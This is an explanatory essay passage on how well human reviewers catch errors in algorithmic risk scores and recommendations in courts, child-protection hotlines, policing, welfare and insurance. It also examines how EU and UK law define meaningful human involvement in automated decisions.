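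Full traces are hard to check for other reasons too. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) called them long, repetitive and badly organised. Several lost track of how the conclusion followed from the premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some searched the web or compared the steps with what they already knew, much as Recchia and colleagues' participants had done for 20 minutes per question.

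## What happens in courts, welfare offices, policing and insurance

In an experiment, researchers decide which recommendations are wrong, and participants have little to do except look for the errors. Judges and officials review recommendations between other duties, and some could lose their jobs over one bad decision. Field studies show what they do under these conditions, but researchers have to work out which recommendations were wrong.

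### Judges and the risk score

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the first few months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), and the rise was larger among people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

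Kentucky's judges evidently did not simply defer to the tool, though we can't tell from these figures whether they were right to depart from it. Judges elsewhere have also often departed from advice. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, rejected as many as 66 per cent of the release recommendations from pretrial staff.

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without providing any new information about the defendant. The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that judges who follow a lenient recommendation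 have less to fear if the defendant then commits a crime.

Virginia gave judges a risk score for sex offenders, and the only change it could justify was a longer sentence for people with high scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that sentences for sex offenders nevertheless became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score may have protected judges from blame when they already wanted to be lenient. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

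### Judging an override without seeing the outcome

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to estimate the quality of judges' overrides, even though no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants and release for the rest. Judges released 54 per cent of the people it recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of the people it recommended releasing. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing court or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

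A strict judge and a lenient judge may predict misconduct equally well and still see different amounts of it, because they release different numbers of people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80 of every 100, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. This separates a judge's skill at distinguishing defendants by risk from the judge's willingness to release them, much as *d′* separates discrimination from willingness to override.

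The judge will have detained some of those 80, so the researchers had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so judges on similar shifts saw similar defendants. Suppose three judges release 80, 90 and 95 per cent of their low-scoring defendants, and misconduct among the people they release is 12, 13 and 13.5 per cent. The rate rises by one point for every ten-point increase in releases. If that trend continues, a judge who released all the low-scoring defendants should see misconduct of about 14 per cent. The algorithm would have had the same rate if it had released exactly this group.

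In the real data, the line usually did not have to extend far, because at least one judge released nearly everyone in the lower-scoring groups. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 13.8 per cent of all defendants the tool recommended releasing would have committed misconduct. Repeating the calculation for other cut-off scores gave them a comparison for every judge.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 per cent did better. The later journal article by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang gives the same shares. The researchers also estimated that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random.

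This last estimate is less certain than the others. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among the people judges released and an estimated 14.7 per cent among all defendants, including those in jail. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, so if these figures are right, only about 9 per cent of the people they detained would have committed misconduct. That is surprisingly low, given that the tool had rated around 40 per cent of those detained as high risk. But the 14.7 per cent estimate could easily be off by two points in either direction, which would put the rate for detained people anywhere from zero to about 20 per cent. The judges may therefore have chosen somewhat better than chance.

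The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable. In one check, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient real judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour among the remaining defendants. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

The judges had a little contextual information. They usually decided before the hearing, using a written report that listed facts the tool did not use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any concerns the pretrial officer had noted. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, the defendant appeared by video, and the judge typically asked no questions, so the woman with the hospital stay would have had little chance to explain herself.

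To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups by their likely performance. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and responded similarly to facts that the tool also had. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone with the same score who wasn't.

The researchers then trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed about equally well, slightly worse than the tool. The better judges did better than the model that imitated them, while the other judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that both groups were responding to contextual information, which helped the better judges and misled the others.

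The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. Unrelated cases also influenced them more. After a hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release other people over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not change significantly. In a survey about money bail decisions, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

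The better judges were also 9.3 percentage points more likely to impose conditions related to drugs or alcohol, such as treatment, and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision. If those conditions helped people stay out of trouble, some of these judges' success came from choosing a good alternative to detention rather than from predicting who was dangerous.

The evidence about the two groups is suggestive at best. Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the better group if the estimated chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so the group probably includes some who did do worse. Of the eight background characteristics tested, only past work in law enforcement predicted membership. Judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group, but with eight characteristics tested, one such result could be luck. The differences in performance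 were not all luck, however, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

Public pressure made judges less willing to override an algorithm's recommendations without helping them see when they should. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

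### When an override serves another purpose

These comparisons assume that a judge who overrides the tool is trying to make a better prediction. If the judge has a different goal, a less accurate decision is not necessarily a mistake.

Virginia's courts provide the best evidence for this objection. In the early 2000s, they introduced a second risk score, for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. It recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those who scored below a cut-off. People just below the cut-off are almost the same as people just above it, so any sudden difference in their sentences must come from the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

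The score therefore influenced judges, but more than half of the people recommended for an alternative still went to jail or prison. Overall, the courts locked up as many nonviolent offenders as before, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Judges departed from the score most systematically for young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so the tool gave young defendants high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. The chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points compared with older ones, but would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the tool.

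A judge who spares a 19-year-old for this reason may fully agree that he is likely to reoffend. An analysis that looks only at reoffending would count the decision as under-reliance, even though the judge weighed the prediction against something the tool was not designed to measure. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac describe the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They also argue that earlier research may have exaggerated how badly judges predict, and that a reluctance to jail teenagers probably affects bail decisions too.

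Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges did worse than the algorithm because they had other aims. They counted only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only arrests for violent crimes. They also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse. When they split the analysis by race, age, education level and type of charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse in every group. A general preference for leniency towards the young can't explain this, because judges also did worse when the analysis compared people of similar age. The less accurate judges didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since the more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

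These tests can't detect every aim. Two defendants of the same age with the same charge may differ in ways that matter to a judge, for instance if one has a job or a sick child. But the law in this city allowed judges to consider such things only as evidence of risk. A judge who jailed fewer parents and more single people would be pursuing another aim, and so would a judge who jailed people for being rude. If both decisions counted as legitimate because they weren't really predictions, no override could be criticized.

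The objection is therefore strong in sentencing, where the law lets judges consider blame, and weaker in bail decisions like these, where the law limits them to considering risk. Even where the objection holds, it justifies having a reviewer for a reason other than catching wrong scores. Virginia's judges were responding to individual circumstances when they spared young people, but that does not show they could tell which scores were wrong.

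### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

The best field evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Call screeners at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a report. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that summarises hundreds of facts from public records in a score from 1 to 20. It predicts whether a child in the report will later need to leave home or become the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of leaving home is high enough, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and screeners need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

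For a time, the tool displayed some wrong scores. A fault made its live database queries return zeros in place of nonzero values, so a family with a long history of contact with the authorities could appear to have none. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used it as a natural test. They recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen in 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores displayed. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

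Screeners had not been ignoring the tool. Before it arrived, they sent a social worker in 58 per cent of cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards in 71 per cent. But when the displayed score was too low, they often investigated anyway. The pattern is clearest among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15:

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Investigated | Accepted for services, if investigated |
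|---|---|---|
| Should have been higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct, or should have been lower | About 30% | 15% |

If we count each investigation in this range as a departure from the score, the screeners' *d′* is about 0.8. That is half the imaginary radiologist's, but far better than the 0.2 that Lai and Tan's participants achieved with hotel reviews.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 43 per cent of cases that had it by mistake and 34 per cent of all cases that had it. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear difference for overestimates.

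A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what a working tool would have displayed, which isn't necessarily wrong about the child. The last column of the table shows that social workers who visited the families were much more likely to offer services where the score should have been higher, so screeners do seem to have found families who needed help.

### How the screeners could correct a score they did not suspect

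Screeners had other information besides the score. They heard the caller's description of what was happening, which the tool never used. They could also open the county's records and see a family's correct history, even while the tool was reading zeros. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it.

These sources may have protected families even if no one noticed that a score was wrong. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 8. The first family's score should have been 16, and a screener who reads its records thinks the risk is about that high. The second family's score is correct, and the screener agrees with it. If the screener always takes the midpoint between the score and their own view, they will put the first family at 12 and the second at 8, and will be more likely to investigate the first. Giving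 advice the same weight in every case is often a poor way to use it, but it still corrects part of an error if the person's own view is sound.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have noticed the fault if the tool had shown the facts behind each score, which implies that they didn't notice it. Showing those facts could also have done harm, because a screener who saw "previous reports: 0" might have believed it and never opened the records.

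Among families who should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. This suggests that the score made no difference to these decisions, yet investigations of such families increased sharply in the month the tool arrived. Perhaps the tool led screeners to pay more attention to the kinds of records it used. The study was retrospective, so it can't show whether this happened.

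De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland, where human errors had led to mistaken sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent crimes. Reviewers may therefore catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other, as the hotline screeners did.

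### Police officers and computer matches

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people in the street with a police watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's trials and published their findings in 2019. Officers in a control room first judged whether each alert was credible. Of 42 alerts, they dismissed 16 and accepted 26. Officers on the street lost four of these people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Only eight of the 22 were correct matches.

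Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to act on an alert unless they had a reason not to. Some officers on the street moved to stop people before the control room had finished checking. Officers still dismissed more than a third of the alerts, so they were not simply obeying the software. If all those dismissals were right, the control room caught 16 of 30 known errors. But nobody stopped the people in the dismissed alerts, so some of them may have been on the watchlist.

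The Metropolitan Police objected to the report's tone and said that the system made a mistake with only about one in 1,000 faces. That figure counts everyone who walked past the camera. An officer with an alert on the screen needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which is a very different number when almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist. (The force has since moved to more accurate software, so the figures from these trials don't describe its current system.)

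The officers on the street had an advantage over the other reviewers in this section, because they could settle the question in minutes by asking for identification. But by then they had already stopped an innocent person, so their check only limited the harm.

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer answers a set of questions, and the tool assigns a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. A 2022 audit by the organisation Eticas reported that officers kept the tool's level in about 95 per cent of cases. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, in a judicial review of 98 killings of women, the tool had rated 55 of the victims as at negligible or low risk.

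Neither figure measures how well officers review the risk levels. Officers should usually agree with a good tool, and even a good tool will rate some women who are later killed as low risk, because killings are rare and far more women are in the low-risk group. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need to know in how many cases an officer could have recognised from the facts available at the time that a woman's level was too low. There may be few such cases, because much of what the officer learns from the woman has already gone into the questionnaire. An officer who overlooked or misread something she said would make the same mistake in both the questionnaire and the review.

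### Reviewing a claim without a reason or the time

Starting in 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to flag childcare benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud. A civil servant then reviewed each high-risk application by hand. Amnesty International found in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. Lacking Dutch citizenship was one of the factors that raised the score.

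An official in this position knows that something may be wrong, but not what. A long file of contracts and invoices usually contains a missing signature or a small discrepancy, and the high score makes it look significant. Finding nothing doesn't rule out fraud, because it may be well hidden. An official who doesn't know that citizenship raised the score also can't discount its effect. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and demanded that many repay large sums, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, because the authority also selected families in other ways and treated small mistakes very harshly.

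Some reviewers have the relevant file and never open it. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, an American health insurer. The system compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for that diagnosis, and sent mismatches to a company doctor to reject. According to the reporters, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said doctors could reject 50 claims at a time in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

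Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, that the reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care, and that the technology is simple sorting software, not AI. It also denied that the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them.

The averages don't show how many denials were mistaken. If the list was sound and the codes were correct, rejecting a mismatch might take no medical judgement. But the one thing a doctor could add was to find out whether a patient had an unusual reason for a test, and a second is too short for that. The software also sent doctors only the claims it proposed to reject, so a doctor had to stop and make a case for any claim they wanted to approve.

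### Advice that fits a stereotype

The citizenship factor in the Dutch model raises the possibility that officials also check advice less carefully when it matches what they already believe about a group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this *selective adherence* and tested it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and decided whether the school should keep the teacher.

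In the first experiment, 605 participants followed a prediction from an algorithm no more closely than one from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the publicity had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also differ from other people for unrelated reasons. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments therefore comes from the public, not from people who make such decisions for a living.

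Field studies have also had mixed results on racial disparities. Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely, and both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. This was partly because judges there were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Green and Chen's participants similarly gave high scores more weight for Black defendants.

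After Allegheny County introduced the tool, investigations of Black children fell slightly and investigations of white children rose slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners followed the mandatory label more readily for Black families or for families in poorer neighbourhoods. Reviewers probably rely on stereotypes most when they have little other information, and these screeners had a detailed account of each family. The studies can't confirm this because the places also differ in their laws, tools and staff.

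### What the hotline screeners had that others lacked

The screeners succeeded without an explanation of the score. Their tool displayed a single number, much as the Dutch model did. But the screeners could use the call and the records to judge whether the child was in danger before they considered the score. The Dutch officials started with the score and had to guess what question it was supposed to answer.

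The screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label, and they still did so in about a third of cases. Real review is evidently possible even when disagreeing takes an extra step. Such a step would probably matter more at the speed ProPublica described, where even opening a file would multiply the time a case takes.

The bail judges are the hardest to compare, since they had the power to override, some contextual information and years of practice, and most of them still did worse than the tool. This may be partly because they had so little information, with a few notes in a report instead of a conversation. But they also faced a different kind of error. The hotline's wrong scores came from bad data, and anyone who opened the right record could see the true facts. The bail tool was working as intended, so most of its errors involved people who did the less likely thing,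 and no record could have identified them in advance. The Allegheny study is therefore good evidence that people can make up for a broken tool, but much weaker evidence that they can improve on the forecasts of a sound one.

The screeners' advantage may also be temporary. All of them had learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started after the tool was introduced would do as well. New screeners can open the same records, but they may never have had to interpret them without a score.

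## What the law asks of human review, and what it assumes

In 2019 Allegheny County's human services department wrote that its child-protection tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because screeners were willing to use their own discretion. The study of the faulty scores later gave this claim some support. Green examined 41 laws, bills and other documents from around the world that deal with human oversight of government algorithms, and found that lawmakers who rely on human review rarely cite such evidence.

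### Three kinds of requirement

Twenty-three of the documents were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned American risk scores for courts and child protection. Green sorted them into three approaches, and each depends on a different assumption about the reviewer.

| Approach | Documents | Assumption about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Any person's involvement makes a decision safer |
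| Insist on human discretion | 14 | People who are free to override will do so in the right cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | People with authority, understanding and all the facts will catch errors |

A company can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Such a rule also doesn't cover tools like the PSA, because a judge already makes the final decision. Twelve of the documents that take this approach let people ask for a human to review an automated decision afterwards.

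Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making relies on human discretion. The 2021 version that Green quotes requires a person to make the final decision whenever a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high or very high impact. Mistakes in these decisions do the most harm, but the higher stakes don't make them easier to spot. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score for courts, told staff to override the score "as appropriate", leaving them to decide when an override was appropriate.

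None of the seven documents that call for meaningful involvement defines it precisely, but they share three elements. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. The evidence on all three is discouraging. Bail judges could disagree with their tool and mostly did so badly, and people who saw the whole formula for apartment prices were worse at correcting its biggest mistake. Green also cites experiments in which a risk score led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, so a judge could read the entire file and still weigh its contents differently because of the score.

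One of Green's two conclusions is that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. The evidence supports this well for forecasts, where the reviewer often knows little that the algorithm doesn't. The evidence is weaker where reviewers can look up the facts, as the hotline screeners could, and Green acknowledges the hotline study as an exception.

His other conclusion is that requiring a reviewer makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Officials can praise an algorithm's accuracy and then answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but also called it a "second opinion" that needs human review. Such statements show how institutions defend their tools, but not that they would have given them up without human reviewers. Court judgments are better evidence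 on this point, because judges have to explain why they allow a tool.

### A court that relied on warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a COMPAS risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because its developer kept the scoring method secret. The court allowed judges to use the score if they exercised discretion and did not let it determine the sentence. It also required warnings to accompany the score, including one that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS rated too many minority offenders as high risk.

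A warning like this doesn't help a judge decide whether a particular defendant's score is too high. A judge who responds by discounting every minority defendant's score will correct some scores but make others less accurate. In Langer and colleagues' terms, the warning changes the judge's response bias but not their sensitivity to errors.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the sentencing judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that may not change any. The court could reply that a score may tip a close case without determining the result. But it still had to rely on the sentencing judge's own account of how much the score had mattered, and people are bad at judging what influenced their decisions. In Kentucky, merely adding a recommendation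 changed bail decisions, and a judge who didn't notice its influence could sincerely have denied it.

### European rules on automated decisions

Many of the laws in Green's survey follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

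Article 22 doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. A group of European regulators advised in 2018 that the person's involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the article in 2023, in a case about credit scores, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and sells the scores to lenders. It argued that only the lenders made decisions about people. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU disagreed. According to the National Law Review, it held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when agreeing or ending a contract. The CJEU left a court in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

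The judgment makes it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work so that one produces the score and another employs someone to pass it on. But the test is whether the lender draws strongly on the score, and a lender can be right to follow a good score closely. In Green and Chen's loan task, people who departed from the algorithm's estimates lost accuracy on average. A bank could therefore avoid Article 22 by giving the score less weight, and wrongly refuse more people as a result.

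Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias, which reviewers are expected to remain aware of, particularly when a system recommends decisions.

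Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after a lesson about automation bias.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. That could exclude many of the cases with the most at stake.

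Suppose each of two checkers would accept 30 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9 per cent. If both find the same lookalikes convincing, both will still accept 30 per cent. Checking separately stops one person from copying the other, but both can still be misled by the same resemblance between two photographs.

Developers don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

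### The UK's choice between review and a right to challenge

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a law firm's guide. Under the replacement, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and a minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

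The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human review it.

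The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists what meaningful involvement requires. A reviewer should assess each decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. Checking a sample isn't enough, because the remaining decisions would have no human involvement. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice, which Burges Salmon expected later in the year (*Automated decision making*, 2026).

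When the ICO examined automated recruitment, most employers believed that their managers reviewed the software's scores properly, but the evidence suggested they did not. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every applicant, but in practice studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

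This is understandable, because managers who need the tool are unlikely to have time to review every red-rated applicant carefully. If 1,000 people apply for a job and the tool rates 700 of them red, spending five minutes on each of the 700 would take more than 58 hours, compared with 35 minutes for a three-second glance at each.

The ICO lets employers choose between reviewing every applicant properly and treating the rejections as automated, which requires safeguards. These safeguards don't apply if a manager was meaningfully involved, so an applicant whom a manager considered carefully but wrongly rejected has no right under these articles to contest the decision. Other laws, such as those on discrimination, still apply. Losing the right to contest would matter little if managers reliably caught the tool's mistakes, but if they don't, applicants are left unable to use it against the mistakes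 that managers missed.

### Testing whether review is real

Regulators have treated how often reviewers disagree with an algorithm as one sign of whether their review is real. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, since their decisions might count as solely automated.

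Green interprets guidance like this as requiring reviewers to disagree routinely. The ICO's wording is more careful, because it allows a reviewer to agree every time if they can prove that their assessment was genuine. But this is hard to prove. A note in the file doesn't show that the reviewer assessed the case, and the reviewer's memory may also be wrong, since pilots in flight simulators have "remembered" checking signs that were never there.

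The override rate doesn't measure whether the overrides were right, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Reviewers who know the rate is being tracked can also raise it by rejecting sound recommendations.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns that if reviewers often change automated decisions after people challenge them, the system may be faulty. Frequent changes are a sensible reason to investigate, but the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change is a poor estimate of how often the system is wrong. Suppose an office automatically refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of the people wrongly refused challenge the decision, and so do ten of those correctly refused. A perfect reviewer will reverse 30 of the 40 challenged refusals, or 75 per cent, although only 10 per cent of all the refusals were wrong.

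The other common test is whether reviewers have the authority to change a decision. Without it, review is pointless, as it was for the pretrial officer who had to enter both missed hearings. The ICO added in 2019 that reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for using that authority, since people who fear for their jobs are unlikely to use it.

But authority is only the last of the five steps of review. A reviewer with full authority can still fail to notice that a recommendation is wrong. Reviewers also need time to use their authority. The manager with 700 red applicants is allowed to interview any of them but doesn't have time to do so.

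To find out whether reviewers catch errors, a regulator would have to compare their decisions with answers known to be right. According to Green, none of the policies he surveyed required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before using the algorithm. He would require evidence from such tests before an agency could adopt one.

### How the reviewer takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the people responsible for it.

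Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy" and said facial recognition had not failed. The investigators had made an obvious mistake, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer.

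But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, which means 24 wrong matches for every right one. A detective who kept every right match and threw out nine in ten of the wrong ones would still pass on more than two wrong matches for each right one. Reviewers would have to be even more accurate than that to make the system reliable, and the detectives hadn't chosen to use it.

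*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while an operator sat at the wheel. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept misclassifying her, because its developers had not programmed it to recognise people crossing outside a crosswalk. It first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the crash.

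Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. Some of the blame was fair, since the operator's job was to watch the road and not to wait for a warning. But the company had asked someone to sit ready for long stretches with nothing to do, a task at which people predictably fail. (The operator was supervising a car that acted by itself, so this is not a case of someone reviewing a recommendation, but the blame fell in the same way.)

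Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should distinguish between different ways of involving a person. They borrow an idea from the theory of computation, in which a program can consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers. Here the person is the oracle, and the arrangements differ in what the program does with the answers:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. A driver accepts or rejects the one route that a navigation system suggests.
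- **Endpoint action:** the machine does its work and then asks one real question, and the answer becomes the result. The driver picks one of several routes.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine consults the person repeatedly, and each answer can change what it does next. The driver and the system work out together when to leave, which roads to take and where to stop.

They interpret Article 22 as generally prohibiting trivial monitoring for significant decisions, and they want lawmakers to encourage involved interaction, in which a person answers questions as the decision is being made. Each question shows the person something about what the machine is doing, which gives them more chances to object. But it also makes blame harder to assign. If an official answers 20 questions and the final decision is wrong, it may be impossible to tell which answer or calculation caused the error. When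 there is only a single decision at the end, anyone can see who approved it, so that person is convenient to blame even if they had no way to check the recommendation.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos cases when nobody can trace a harm to one cause. Some workers had developed a fatal cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and they could not prove whose asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure, though Parliament soon made each employer liable for the full amount in such cases. Following the Lords' approach, courts could hold a developer or employer liable for its contribution to a bad decision, instead of leaving the reviewer with all the liability.

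However, the case for involved interaction is mostly theoretical. Chiodo and colleagues did not test whether it helps people catch errors, and the transcripts Recchia and colleagues analysed give some reason to doubt that longer exchanges help.

### What review can still do if reviewers miss errors

There are reasons to have a reviewer besides catching errors. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found being assessed by an algorithm dehumanising. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, thinks people want humans involved so that someone can justify decisions to them and they can argue with those decisions. He doubts that reviewers with strict instructions and little power can provide this.

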